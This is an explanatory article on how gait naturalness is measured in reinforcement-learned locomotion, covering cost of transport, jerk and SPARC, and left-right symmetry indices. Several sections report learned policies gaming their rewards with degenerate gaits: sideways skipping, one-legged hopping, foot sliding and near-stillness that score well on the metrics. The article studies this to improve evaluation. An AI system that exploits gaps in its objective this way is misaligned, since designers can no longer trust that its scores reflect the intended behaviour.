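# Quantitative metrics of gait naturalness in learned locomotion

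## What counts as a natural gait, and how learned walking goes wrong

A gait is the repeating pattern of limb movements a legged body uses to travel, such as walking, running, trotting or hopping. Engineers and animators often design gaits with reinforcement learning, in which a program controls a simulated body or a robot and adjusts itself to get a higher score. The resulting controllers can reach the right speed and stay upright while limping, shuffling, hopping or trembling. Researchers use metrics of gait naturalness to detect these faults. Some metrics come from the study of animal and human walking (energy per metre, the difference between left and right steps, the timing of foot contacts), one measures how jerky a movement is, and others measure the statistical distance between learned motion and recordings of people.

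### The parts of a stride

A stride runs from one landing of a foot to the next landing of the same foot, so each leg takes one step. During stance the foot is on the ground, and during swing it is in the air. The share of the stride that a foot spends in stance is its duty factor. In *Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies*, Hafner, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave each foot of a simulated dog-like robot 0.3 seconds of stance and 0.1 seconds of swing for walking, a duty factor of 0.75. For trotting they chose 0.2 and 0.1 seconds, or 0.67. When two legs move half a stride apart, a duty factor above 0.5 means that the stances of the two feet overlap, as in walking, and one below 0.5 means that both feet are sometimes in the air, as in running.

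A joint angle is the angle between two neighbouring segments of the body, such as the thigh and shin at the knee. Joint torque is the turning force that muscles or a motor apply at the joint, measured in newton-metres. Joint power is the torque multiplied by the joint's turning speed, so a knee that straightens at 3 radians per second (about 170 degrees per second) under a torque of 40 newton-metres delivers 120 watts. Power is negative when the joint turns against the torque, as when someone walks downstairs and the thigh muscles slow the bending of the knee.

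Motion capture records how a person or animal moves. Typically, cameras track markers on the body, and software turns the tracks into joint angles, many times a second. A robot has different limb lengths, joints and weight distribution, so the recording must be converted to fit its body. This conversion, called retargeting, can introduce errors. In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017) mapped clips of various people onto one simulated figure with 56 joint angles, and some body parts sank into the floor or floated above it. *T-GMP* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still lists floating feet and excessive body tilt among the faults of retargeted motion. Researchers also sometimes change the motion deliberately. In *Learning natural locomotion behaviors for humanoid robots using human bias*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2020) set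 the sideways and twisting angles of the hips to zero because their robot has wider feet than a person and might have tripped over them. The "human motion" against which a robot is judged has therefore already been altered from the original recording.

### How a policy learns to walk

The learned controller, called a policy, maps what the body senses to motor commands. In practice it is nearly always a neural network. Yang and colleagues used a typical setup with a simulation of the humanoid robot Valkyrie. Twenty-five times a second, the network receives the joint angles and velocities, the tilt of the pelvis, the forces under the feet and a few other quantities, and outputs a target angle for each of 15 joints in the waist and legs. A simple feedback controller, running 500 times a second, converts the difference between the target and actual angles into torque.

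After every step of the network the simulator computes a reward, a number that the designer has defined in advance. Training maximises the sum of these numbers over time, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t=\sum_{l}\gamma^{\,l}\,r_{t+l}$$

Here $r_{t+l}$ is the reward $l$ steps into the future and $\gamma$ is a discount factor a little below 1. Yang and colleagues chose about 0.95, so a reward 13 steps away (half a second, roughly one footstep) counts half as much as an immediate one. The training algorithm runs the policy with some random variation, compares the outcome of each action with what the policy usually achieves, and shifts the network towards the actions that did better. It repeats this until the score stops rising. The procedure includes no description of how a leg swings forward or what walking looks like unless the designer adds one.

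### Why the reward leaves the gait open

Many movements satisfy the obvious reward for locomotion, which is forward speed with the trial ending if the body falls. In *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples*, Ordonez-Apraez, Agudo and colleagues (2021) point out that a person can travel at 2 metres per second by jogging, jumping, limping or using a single leg. They attribute the small variety of gaits within an animal species to a tendency to choose movements that are stable and save energy, which a reward for speed alone does not encourage.

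A well-documented early case comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained simulated bodies to cross courses with hurdles, gaps and walls, and kept the reward simple on purpose, to find out whether varied terrain would produce skilled movement by itself. For the humanoid, a figure with 21 powered joint movements, the reward at each step was

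$$r=\min(v_x,v_{\max})-0.005\,(v_x^2+v_y^2)-0.05\,y^2-0.02\,\lVert u\rVert^2+0.02$$

where $v_x$ is the speed along the track, $v_y$ the sideways speed, $y$ the distance from the centre line and $u$ the list of control signals to the joints. The final 0.02 is a small bonus for not having fallen yet. The cap $v_{\max}$ was usually 4 metres per second, which is a limit on the speed that earned reward and not a speed that anyone measured. In one version a trial ended when the head came within 1.1 metres of the ground, and in another when it came within 0.9 metres of the feet.

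For a figure moving straight down the centre line at 2 metres per second, the speed term adds 2, the first penalty subtracts 0.02 and the bonus adds it back. The reward is therefore exactly $2-0.02\lVert u\rVert^2$, whether the figure jogs, hops on both feet or skips sideways. No term refers to the arms, the difference between left and right, or the direction the body faces. Only the effort term can separate these gaits, and going 0.1 metres per second faster makes up for about 4.9 extra units of $\lVert u\rVert^2$, so a thrashing gait can earn a higher reward if it is slightly faster.

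Heess and colleagues write that the humanoid was prone to exploit gaps in the task specification or to get stuck, which resulted in "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". Repeated runs with identical settings but different random starting values (seeds) produced markedly different behaviour. Some of those differences went along with differences in score, but others did not, so two figures could move differently and earn the same reward, which was all that training took into account. For every terrain, they also obtained several humanoids that performed well and were pleasant to watch, so the simple reward permits good gaits but does not select for them. In *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*, a summary for general readers, Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) concede that movements learned from scratch "often do not look human-like".

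Because the reward does not determine the gait, incidental details of training do. Merel and colleagues rewarded a simulated humanoid for moving forward and varied only the pose in which each trial began. Starting from random poses produced what they call an "extremely unnatural sideways skip", while starting from motion capture poses produced a gait that was still awkward but clearly closer to running. They describe the effect as reliable. The search method also affects the gait. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI (2017) trained a humanoid by randomly perturbing the whole network and keeping the changes that raised the score. Some of their humanoids walked sideways and some backwards, which they say never happens with TRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on the same task.

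Gaits like these, which earn high reward but aren't the walking or running the designer wanted, are degenerate gaits. They remained a problem after 2017. Guo and colleagues say stiffness and unnatural joint positions motivated their work on a full-size humanoid robot, and they blame hand-written rewards for both.

### Three meanings of "natural"

Calling a gait unnatural can mean at least three things, and papers on locomotion slide between them easily.

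One criterion for a natural gait is economy, because animals use little energy for the distance they cover. The usual measure is the cost of transport, the energy used per unit of body weight and distance. However, the most economical gait depends on the body. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues trained a two-legged robot of 1.3 kilograms and a four-legged one of 2.2 kilograms, and note that both are abnormally light and have overpowered joints, so their dynamics differ from those of any animal. There is no strong reason to expect the most economical gait of such a robot to resemble that of an ostrich or a cat.

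"Natural" can also mean close to recorded motion. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Quantifying Natural Human Motion*, Ren, Patrick and colleagues (2005) quantify naturalness "as defined by a large database". They fitted statistical models to the recorded movement of single joints, limbs and the whole body, then classified new motions as natural or unnatural by how well they fit the models. The classification therefore depends on who was recorded and what they were doing.

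The last meaning of naturalness is that people who watch the motion judge it natural. Ren and colleagues treat this separately and compare their models' output with viewers' judgments. Guo and colleagues are less careful. Under the single heading of motion naturalness, they report both a statistical distance to motion capture and measurements of joint torques and accelerations. They take smaller fluctuations in torque and acceleration as a sign of smoother, more natural motion. But smoothness and similarity to motion capture are different properties, and a gait can have one without the other.

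Three invented gaits show how the meanings separate. Take economy and the eye of the observer first. A woman with a blister on her heel sets that foot down gingerly and hurries off it again. She spends more energy per metre than she would on a good day, yet nobody who sees her doubts that a person is walking. (Whether they would call her gait "natural" may depend on the question. "Does this move like a human?" and "Is this a normal walk?" could well get different answers.)

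A gait can also be economical without resembling recorded human walking. A two-legged robot with backward-bending knees and long springs in its shins would have a very low cost of transport, because the springs would store energy at each landing and return it at take-off, leaving little work for the motors. Its joint angles would be far from anything in a database of human walking. The reverse seems to occur in existing robots. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) reports hip and knee angles that correlate closely with human ones, but a different pattern of energy at the joints.

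The last pair is closeness to recordings and observers' judgment. A copy of a recorded human stride could be exact except for a one-degree tremor at the knee, ten times a second. The copy is never more than one degree off, so its distance from the original is nearly zero if only joint angles are compared. But peak acceleration grows with amplitude and with the square of frequency. If the knee swings 30 degrees to either side of its middle position once a second, the tremor is 30 times smaller and 10 times faster than the stride, so its peak acceleration is $10^2/30$, or about 3.3 times, that of the stride. A viewer would probably see a shaking leg. Merel and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a humanoid to imitate motion capture through its joint angles and velocities, and the arms moved jerkily. They suspected that small errors add up along the chain of joints from torso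 to hand. The motion improved greatly once they compared the positions of hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis instead.

Hafner and colleagues ran an experiment in which all three meanings of "natural" gave different results. They simulated a robot the size of a toy poodle with five ways of controlling its spine, and 49 people picked the most and least natural gait from side-by-side videos. The version with a rigid spine was the most energy-efficient but ranked third for naturalness. The version whose spine followed measurements of real dogs was the least efficient and ranked last. This evidence is only suggestive, because the controllers were hand-designed rather than learned, only the spine followed real data, and those data came from beagles, whose size and weight distribution differ from the robot's. Hafner and colleagues favour this mismatch as the explanation for the dog-based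 gait's low ranking. Efficiency and judged naturalness did agree in some cases. Among the four versions with a moving spine, the two rankings matched exactly in turning and nearly in trotting, but were unrelated in walking.

### A test and a training target

Researchers can either train a policy for speed and balance and then test it with a measure of naturalness, or include the measure in the reward so that training improves it directly. Yang and colleagues took the second approach, rewarding a simulated robot more the closer each joint came to its reference angle and adding a point whenever its feet touched the ground in the reference pattern. Merel and colleagues used a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish recorded motion from generated motion, and rewarded the policy when the discriminator classified its movement as recorded.

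A measure that works well as a test can fail as a reward. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A high score may usually indicate natural movement among gaits that were not trained to raise it, but training on the score favours any gait that raises it, including unnatural ones. Left-right symmetry, for example, distinguishes a limp from an ordinary walk, but a policy rewarded for symmetry can get a perfect score by hopping with both feet together.

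The evaluation can also overlap with the training objective in less obvious ways. Guo and colleagues used a discriminator to reward their policy for moving like examples derived from motion capture, then reported that its motion was closer to motion capture than that of the alternatives they tried. The reward and the test use different formulas, but both are based on motion capture. The result is good evidence that the training worked, but much weaker evidence that the robot walks efficiently or that people would find its walk natural.

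## What cost of transport and jerk measure, and what they miss

Cost of transport measures how efficiently a body travels, and jerk measures how smoothly it moves. Each metric has several versions, which can rank the same two gaits in opposite orders. Some gaits that no viewer would accept as walking also score well on both.

### What counts as energy

As a formula, the cost of transport is

$$\text{CoT}=\frac{E}{mgd}=\frac{P}{mgv}$$

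Here $E$ is the energy used over the distance $d$, $m$ is the mass, $g$ is 9.81 m/s², $P$ is the average power and $v$ is the average speed. Lifting a body by a height $h$ takes energy $mgh$, so a cost of transport of 0.3 means that each metre of travel uses as much energy as raising the body 30 centimetres. Dividing by $mgd$ makes it possible to compare small robots with large ones, but the definition leaves open which energy uses to count in $E$.

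Take a robot of 35 kilograms walking at 1 metre per second. Summed over all joints, its motors deliver on average 100 watts of positive power, which drives the motion, and 60 watts of negative power, which brakes it. The robot weighs 343 newtons, and its score depends on how the braking enters the sum:

| What counts as energy | Power in the example | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
| Positive joint work only | 100 W | 0.29 |
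| Absolute joint work (driving plus braking) | 160 W | 0.47 |
| Net joint work (driving minus braking) | 40 W | 0.12 |

Each way of counting work makes a different assumption about braking. Counting only positive work assumes that braking neither uses nor recovers energy. Counting absolute work assumes that a joule of braking uses as much energy as a joule of driving, and counting net work assumes that the motors recover all the braking energy for later use.

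Recent papers differ on how to count negative work in the cost of transport. *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts only positive work for a four-legged robot trained to trot, bound and gallop. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) counts absolute work for the Unitree G1, a 33-kilogram humanoid, and also reports the positive and negative parts separately. For its ordinary policy at 1 metre per second, the positive part is 0.327 and the negative part is 0.121. The same gait therefore scores 0.45 if absolute work is counted, 0.33 if only positive work is counted, and 0.21 if net work is counted. Switching from absolute to positive work lowers the score by 27%, far more than the 9.7% that the paper's training method saves at that speed.

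Sometimes a paper's definition doesn't make clear whether braking work is subtracted from driving work. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2026) defines cost of transport as $|P|/(mgv)$, where $P$ is the average power. Read literally, this measures net work, because braking offsets driving in the average before the absolute value is taken. $|P|$ could also be shorthand for the average of the absolute power, which would be four times as large for the 35-kilogram robot.

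Even "positive work only" can be calculated in two ways. Ding and colleagues discard each joint's negative power and then add up the joints. *Kinodynamic Model Predictive Control for Energy Efficient Locomotion of Legged Robots* (2025) adds up the joints first and discards the total only when it is negative. If a hip drives at 100 watts while a knee brakes at 60, the mechanical power is 100 watts by the first method and 40 by the second. Adding first is equivalent to assuming that the power absorbed by the braking motor can be used by the driving one.

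The spread can be much wider for fast gaits. *Trunk Pitch Oscillations for Energy Trade-offs in Bipedal Running Birds and Robots* (2019) scores one simulated runner in all three ways. At 10 metres per second its cost of transport is 0.65 with net hip power, 1.7 with positive and 1.6 with absolute power. (The last two can't both follow from the definitions above, since absolute work is never less than positive work, so it would be unwise to lean on the exact values.)

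The choice of convention can reverse a ranking as well as rescale the scores. Suppose a second gait of the same 35-kilogram robot needs 110 watts of driving power and only 30 watts of braking. Its cost of transport is higher than the original gait's when calculated from positive work (0.32 against 0.29) or net work (0.23 against 0.12), but lower when calculated from absolute work (0.41 against 0.47).

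### Heat and standby power

A motor uses energy even when nothing turns. To produce torque it needs current, and a current $i$ through windings of resistance $R$ produces heat at the rate $i^2R$. A motor that holds a bent knee still therefore drains the battery while its joint power is zero. *Kinodynamic Model Predictive Control* includes this heat:

$$P=\max(\tau^{\top}\dot q,\,0)+\left\lVert \tau/K_t\right\rVert^2R$$

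The first term is the joint power, and $\tau/K_t$ converts the torques into currents. With that model's resistance of 0.17 ohms, a current of 10 amperes in each of four leg motors produces 68 watts of heat, which would add 0.20 to the 35-kilogram robot's cost of transport. A policy that walks in a permanent crouch can therefore look efficient when measured by joint work and still drain its battery quickly.

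*Spring-Brake! Handed Shearing Auxetics Improve Efficiency of Hopping and Standing* (2025) compares a hopping robotic leg with and without a 3D-printed spring alongside its motor, over 64 to 77 hops for each load. With the spring, hopping used less energy at every load. All of the saving came from reduced motor heat, while net mechanical work went up. Counting only net mechanical work would therefore have made the spring seem to reduce efficiency.

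On a physical robot, researchers can measure electrical power instead of modelling heat. *Embodied Design for Enhanced Flipper-Based Locomotion in Complex Terrains* (2024) multiplies the supply voltage by the current that six motors draw, which captures heat and mechanical work together. *Passive knee flexion increases forward impulse of the trailing leg* (2024) also starts from measured current, but subtracts the motor electronics' idle draw and removes negative values.

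Idle power can make up most of a robot's total power consumption. Mugatu, the robot in *The Simplest Walking Robot* (2023), has two rigid bodies and a single motor, and its best cost of transport is 5.3, about three times that of a comparable small robot. Its power consumption hardly changed with the size or frequency of its steps. The paper suggests that electronics other than the motor may dominate, or that the motor needs about the same power whatever the step. If the other electronics dominate, the 5.3 mostly reflects their power consumption rather than the gait.

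### Why the human figure is not comparable

People walking at a comfortable speed use about 0.8 calories (3.35 joules) per kilogram per metre. Dividing by $g$ gives a cost of transport of about 0.34. *Bipedal locomotion using variable stiffness actuation* (2017) reports a cost of transport of 0.34 for its simulated walker, which it places in the same range as human walking.

The human figure measures metabolic energy, which physiologists estimate from the oxygen a person consumes. It therefore includes the heat that muscles give off, the energy used to hold a joint still, and normally the energy the body would use at rest. The figure for the simulated walker covers only the mechanical work of its actuators, and it depends heavily on what the simulation includes. The same paper reports 0.003 for a model without a swinging leg and 0.32 once a swinging leg is added.

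Converting the human figure into mechanical work would make the comparison fairer. Muscles turn roughly a quarter of their chemical energy into work, so 0.34 corresponds to about 0.085, or less after subtracting the energy used at rest. By that rough conversion, the G1's 0.33 of positive work is nearly four times a person's per metre and unit of weight, whereas a direct comparison with the metabolic figure would make the two look about equally efficient. Even converted figures need care because, as Choi and colleagues note, estimates of human joint power include energy that tendons store and return, which has no counterpart in the work of a robot's motors.

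### Why speeds must match

The cost of transport grows without limit as speed approaches zero, because a body uses power even when it stands still. If the 35-kilogram robot draws a constant 50 watts for its computers and sensors, that adds 0.15 to its cost of transport at 1 metre per second, 1.5 at 0.1 metres per second and 15 at 0.01 metres per second.

The results of Ding and colleagues show this effect. Their full policy has a cost of transport of 2.86 at a commanded speed of 0.2 metres per second and 1.10 at 0.5. Multiplying each score by its speed gives the power per unit of weight, which is 0.57 at the lower speed and 0.55 at the higher. The robot used almost the same power at both speeds, so nearly all of the difference in score comes from dividing by a smaller number, and the higher score is not evidence that the robot walks badly when it walks slowly.

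Two policies can also walk at different speeds when given the same command. In one comparison by Choi and colleagues, policies trained with a discriminator on human walking clips moved at 0.86 to 1.00 metres per second, while those trained without it moved at about 1.23. To correct for this, the researchers grouped the trials by actual speed, used only the range that all policies covered, and weighted each group equally. The energy saving credited to the discriminator rose from 8.0% to 11.7% after the correction, though both figures varied a lot between training runs.

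Cost of transport can also mislead when failed trials are excluded. Choi and colleagues leave out trials in which the robot covered less than half a metre, because the ratio would become very large, and report separately how often the robot got stuck. Bellegarda and Ijspeert compute energy only for robots that finish the course, and report the success rate separately. Both choices are sensible, but they mean a policy can have a low cost of transport and still often go nowhere or fall over.

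### Jerk, and versions of it without units

Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, or the third derivative of position, in metres per second cubed:

$$j(t)=\frac{d^3x}{dt^3}$$

The use of jerk to measure smoothness comes from research on arm movements. When healthy people reach for an object, the speed of the hand rises and falls in a single bell-shaped curve, close to the curve with the least possible jerk. After a stroke, the speed curve often has several peaks. *On the analysis of movement smoothness* (Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues, 2015) reviews the measures that grew out of this observation and defines smoothness as the absence of interruptions, regardless of the movement's size and duration.

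Plain jerk does not meet that definition. If a foot follows the path $x(t)$ at twice the speed, $x(2t)$, each derivative brings out another factor of 2. The velocity doubles, the acceleration is four times as large and the jerk eight times, so average squared jerk goes up 64-fold. The movement has the same shape at both speeds, but the slower version scores as far smoother. Hogan and Sternad, who had proposed mean squared jerk as a measure of smoothness, later noticed this problem, according to Balasubramanian and colleagues.

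Dimensionless jerk removes the dependence on size and speed. For a movement that lasts from $t_1$ to $t_2$, with speed $v(t)$ and peak speed $v_{\text{peak}}$, it is

$$\text{DLJ}=-\frac{(t_2-t_1)^3}{v_{\text{peak}}^2}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}\left|\frac{d^2v}{dt^2}\right|^2dt$$

Because of the minus sign, higher values mean smoother movement. Balasubramanian and colleagues print the exponent on the duration as 5, but with the squared peak speed in the denominator, that leaves units of seconds squared. An exponent of 5 is correct for the other common form, which divides by the squared distance instead. *Evaluation of Gait Smoothness in Patients with Stroke Undergoing Rehabilitation* uses the correct exponent of 3 and applies the measure to the speed of the body's centre of mass between one heel strike and the next.

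Dimensionless jerk (DLJ) varies over a very wide range, so researchers usually take its logarithm, $\text{LDLJ}=-\ln|\text{DLJ}|$. The reaching movement with the least possible jerk has a DLJ of about −205 and an LDLJ of about −5.3.

Spectral arc length avoids differentiating the movement at all. Balasubramanian and colleagues introduced it in an earlier paper and revised it in 2015 under the name SPARC. The method breaks the speed curve into frequencies. $V(\omega)$ is the strength of each frequency, and $\hat V(\omega)=V(\omega)/V(0)$ is the same curve scaled to start at 1. The score is minus the length of that curve:

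$$\text{SPARC}=-\int_0^{\omega_c}\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{\omega_c}\right)^2+\left(\frac{d\hat V}{d\omega}\right)^2}\,d\omega$$

A smooth movement contains mostly low frequencies, so its curve drops once and stays down. Interruptions add bumps that lengthen the curve. The shortest path from a height of 1 to 0 over a width of 1 is a straight line of length $\sqrt2$, so the best possible score is about −1.4. The original version measured the curve up to a fixed limit of 20 hertz. SPARC instead sets the upper limit $\omega_c$ at the frequency above which the curve stays under a chosen threshold, capped at a fixed maximum, which makes the score independent of the movement's speed.

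There is evidence that SPARC detects abnormal walking in people. In *SPARC*, Beck, Herman and colleagues (2018) put a motion sensor on the lower backs of 101 patients with Parkinson's disease and 39 healthy people. The healthy group scored −5.17 on average, patients on medication −6.11 and the same patients off medication −6.74, even though the healthy group was 13 years older. The healthy score is far below −1.4 because walking is rhythmic and every step adds to the peaks in the spectrum. Balasubramanian and colleagues stress that smoothness scores from different tasks are not comparable, so there is little to learn from comparing a walking robot's score with a reaching arm's.

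Much of the other evidence about these measures comes from arm movement. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a systematic review that found SPARC to be the only valid measure of smoothness for reaching after a stroke. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* describes a study in which most smoothness measures improved as patients recovered, but one based on jerk got worse.

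### Noise and filtering

Jerk amplifies measurement error severely. From four successive positions, $\Delta t$ seconds apart, the simplest estimate is

$$j\approx\frac{x_3-3x_2+3x_1-x_0}{\Delta t^3}$$

If each position has an independent random error of typical size $\sigma$, the errors in the numerator combine to $\sigma\sqrt{1+9+9+1}$, or about $4.5\,\sigma$. With an error of 1 millimetre and 100 measurements a second, the false jerk is about 4,500 m/s³. At 50 measurements a second, it is about 560 m/s³, because $\Delta t^3$ is eight times larger.

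A foot that swings forward 1.2 metres in 0.4 seconds along the smoothest possible path has a typical jerk of about 500 m/s³. At 100 measurements a second, the jerk from measurement error is nearly nine times that, and a faster camera increases it further. A simulator reports positions without this error, so if a researcher compares a simulated walk with motion capture using unfiltered jerk, the simulation will probably score as smoother however it moves.

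The usual remedy is a low-pass filter, which suppresses high frequencies before the calculation, but there is no agreed cutoff frequency. *Speed-driven transitions between discrete and rhythmic dynamics in walking* filters marker positions at 10 hertz, and *Relationship between Tissue Gliding of the Lateral Thigh and Gait Parameters*, a study of patients with hip fractures, filters accelerations at 2 hertz before computing jerk.

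The choice of filter affects whether jerk reveals the sort of fault it should. In the invented example, a recorded stride has a one-degree tremor at the knee, ten times a second, and the tremor's peak jerk is $10^3/30$, or about 33, times that of the stride. The 10-hertz filter, run once forwards and once backwards over the data, halves the tremor. A typical 2-hertz filter (second order, one pass) leaves about 4% of it. SPARC has the same weakness, because Beck and colleagues ignore everything above 5 hertz.

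### Cheaper substitutes

In training, designers rarely penalise jerk itself, but use quantities that are easier to get. Joint acceleration takes only one derivative of the joint velocity, so noise affects it much less than jerk. Bellegarda and Ijspeert use its average size over the 12 joints to measure smoothness. A simpler option is to penalise changes in the policy's output from one step to the next, with a term such as $-\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert^2$, where $a_t$ is the list of motor commands at step $t$. This needs no measurement, because the program already has both lists.

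The substitutes don't measure the same thing as jerk. If the commands are target joint angles, as they were for the simulated Valkyrie robot, the change from one control step to the next is roughly the joint's speed multiplied by the step's duration. Penalising that change discourages fast movement even when it is smooth. Doubling a movement's speed doubles the change in commands, quadruples the acceleration and increases the jerk eightfold. In Bellegarda and Ijspeert's controller, the commands set body height, foot clearance and the rhythm of each leg, so the penalty is even less directly related to joint motion. They say that it relates only indirectly to joint acceleration.

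The shape of the penalty matters as well. Ding and colleagues penalise changes in torque by

$$-0.1\left(1-e^{-0.1\lVert\tau_t-\tau_{t-1}\rVert_1}\right)$$

where the double bars stand for the sum of the changes over all joints. A total change of 30 newton-metres costs 0.095, and a change of 300 costs 0.1. A policy that already shakes moderately has almost nothing to lose by shaking violently, at least as far as this term goes.

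Smoothness and economy also favour different gaits. Bellegarda and Ijspeert trained one controller to perform 11 four-legged gaits and compared them over seven kinds of terrain at four speeds. The gait with the lowest cost of transport was rarely also the best on joint acceleration and on steadiness of the body. Another policy, with no prescribed leg coordination, had the lowest joint acceleration in most conditions but was seldom the most economical.

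### Bad gaits that score well

When a robot walks at a steady speed on level ground, its body has as much energy at the end of a stride as at the start. The net work of its joints over the stride therefore equals the energy it loses elsewhere, mainly in impacts and slipping. A cost of transport based on net work does not count the effort of flailing the arms, because the energy the joints put into the arms cancels the energy they take out. Using absolute work would count both, so flailing would raise the score.

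The tremor is hard to detect under any of the conventions. If the shin and foot have a moment of inertia of 0.1 kg·m², speeding them up 20 times a second (twice in each cycle) takes about 1.2 watts, which adds only around 1% to the 100 watts of positive power in the example. A limp can leave the total unchanged. If one leg delivers 70 watts and the other 30, the sum is still 100, and the formula has no term for how the legs share the work. In some runs by Choi and colleagues, a penalty on positive work led the robot to move on one leg, well off the commanded speed, even though the reward still included a term for keeping to that speed. Adding a bonus for moving in the right direction at any speed within a broad range prevented this.

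A robot that slides its feet along the floor scores well on both energy and smoothness. If it drags one foot forward without lifting it, friction adds at most $\mu w$ to the cost of transport, where $w$ is the share of the robot's weight on that foot and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. With a fifth of the weight on the foot and a coefficient of 0.5, that is 0.10, which is small compared with 0.33 for the walking G1, and the robot saves the work of lifting the foot and the energy lost on landing. A slippery floor reduces the friction further. A foot sliding at constant speed also has no jerk, so its dimensionless jerk is zero and the logarithmic version of the score is infinitely good. In normal walking, each foot has to stop once per stride, and Balasubramanian and colleagues call a stop in the middle of a movement an extreme form of interruption. Ding and colleagues guard against gliding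 with a separate penalty on the speed of any foot that should be standing on the ground.

Tiny, stiff steps are economical for a different reason. Treat the legs as rigid struts of length $L$. The body then travels in a series of arcs, and at each step of length $s$ its velocity must turn through an angle of about $s/L$. If the landing leg absorbs the whole change, the energy lost per step is about $\tfrac12 m(vs/L)^2$, and dividing by the weight and the step length gives

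$$\text{CoT}_{\text{landing}}\approx\frac{v^2s}{2gL^2}$$

For legs of 0.8 metres and a speed of 1 metre per second, the cost of transport is 0.048 with 60-centimetre steps and 0.008 with 10-centimetre steps, before counting the energy used to swing the legs. A locked knee doesn't turn, so the torque that holds it straight does no work. Shorter steps do require swinging the legs more often, which takes more energy. This helps to keep people from shuffling, but the extra energy is small for a robot with light legs, and counting only net work leaves most of it out.

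Tiny steps raise jerk only at full speed. To walk at 1 metre per second with steps a sixth of the usual length, the robot must step six times as often. Its joints move through a sixth of the angle at six times the frequency, so their speed stays the same, their acceleration rises sixfold and their jerk rises 36-fold. A penalty on changes in target angles would hardly change. If the robot instead keeps a normal rhythm and walks at 0.17 metres per second, its jerk is a sixth of the normal value, so it scores as smoother than a normal walk.

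Near-stillness is the limit of this. A robot that stands and sways slightly has almost no jerk, joint acceleration or change in commands, and little joint power. Of the plain measures, only the cost of transport gives it away, by becoming enormous, and that is just the kind of trial that evaluators leave out of the average. (Dimensionless jerk is no help for a robot that stands perfectly still, because it becomes zero divided by zero.)

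A natural gait can also score badly, and heel strike is the clearest case. Someone walking normally lands on the heel, and the ground stops it abruptly. Suppose the heel comes down at 0.5 m/s and stops within 10 milliseconds. If the deceleration rises and falls evenly, it peaks at 100 m/s² after 5 milliseconds, so the jerk is 20,000 m/s³. The smoothest possible swing of the same foot peaks at about 1,100 m/s³. A robot that lowers a flat foot and brings it to rest just before contact avoids the spike, so it scores as smoother than a healthy person. Filtering the data at 2 Hz would remove most of the effect of heel strike on the score, but it would also remove most of any tremor.

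## What symmetry and foot-contact measures capture, and what they miss

Symmetry measures compare the legs with each other, so they can detect a limp that the cost of transport misses. Foot-contact measures record when each foot touches the ground. In one control experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a humanoid policy under gravity that always pulled slightly forwards, as on a 5-degree downhill slope, and then tested it on level ground. At 0.5 metres per second, its cost of transport was only 8% higher than that of a policy trained without the slope, but its score for left-right symmetry was 33% lower. (Its error in speed had also nearly tripled, so symmetry was not the only warning sign.)

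### The symmetry index and the stance-time ratio

The symmetry index divides the difference between a left-side and a right-side quantity by their average size:

$$\text{SI}=\frac{2\,|L-R|}{|L|+|R|}$$

$L$ and $R$ can be stance times, step lengths, peak forces or any other quantity measured on both legs. The index is 0 when the two sides are equal and 2 when one of them is zero. Many papers report it as a percentage.

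*On Learning Symmetric Locomotion* (Abdolhosseini, Ling et al., 2019) refers to a measure of gait symmetry as the Robinson symmetry index, after a 1987 clinical study. The index was first used to compare how nine patients with a stiff joint between the spine and the pelvis walked across a force plate before and after chiropractic treatment. Those with an uneven gait tended to walk more evenly afterwards.

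Choi and colleagues use a simpler score, the shorter of the two average stance times divided by the longer:

$$\rho=\frac{\min(\bar T_L,\bar T_R)}{\max(\bar T_L,\bar T_R)}$$

Suppose a robot stands on its left foot for 0.60 seconds per stride and on its right for 0.50. The symmetry index (SI) is the difference divided by the average, 0.10/0.55, or 0.18. The ratio $\rho$ of the shorter time to the longer is 0.50/0.60, or 0.83. For positive quantities, either score can be computed from the other, since $\text{SI}=2(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. Choi and colleagues report ratios of 0.93 to 0.98 for their main forward-walking policies, which correspond to indices of about 0.07 to 0.02.

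Averaging the stance times before comparing them can hide an obvious fault. If the left foot's stance alternates between 0.40 and 0.80 seconds while the right foot's is always 0.60, both averages are 0.60 and the ratio is 1. The ratio also doesn't measure how often each foot lands. A robot that hops on its left leg and puts the right foot down only on every second hop also scores 1 if each contact lasts equally long.

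### Angles near zero

The index suits stance times because they are positive and well away from zero. Joint angles can be negative or close to zero. If one ankle is at 1 degree and the other at −1, the index is 2, the worst possible score, although the angles differ by only 2 degrees. Ankles at 30 and −30 degrees get the same score. Knees bent at 60 and 62 degrees also differ by 2 degrees, but their index is only 0.03.

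The original formula has $L+R$ in the denominator, without absolute values, so it has no upper limit when $L$ and $R$ have opposite signs. In *Asymmetries in ground reaction force patterns in normal human gait*, Herzog, Nigg and colleagues (1989) proposed a symmetry index for healthy walking and tried to establish its normal range. They calculated the index for 34 variables from 62 people, who each stepped on a force plate five times with each leg. The limits that contained 95% of the scores ranged from ±4% for one variable to more than ±13,000% for another. The very large values came from variables that were close to zero or occurred at clearly different moments in the stride.

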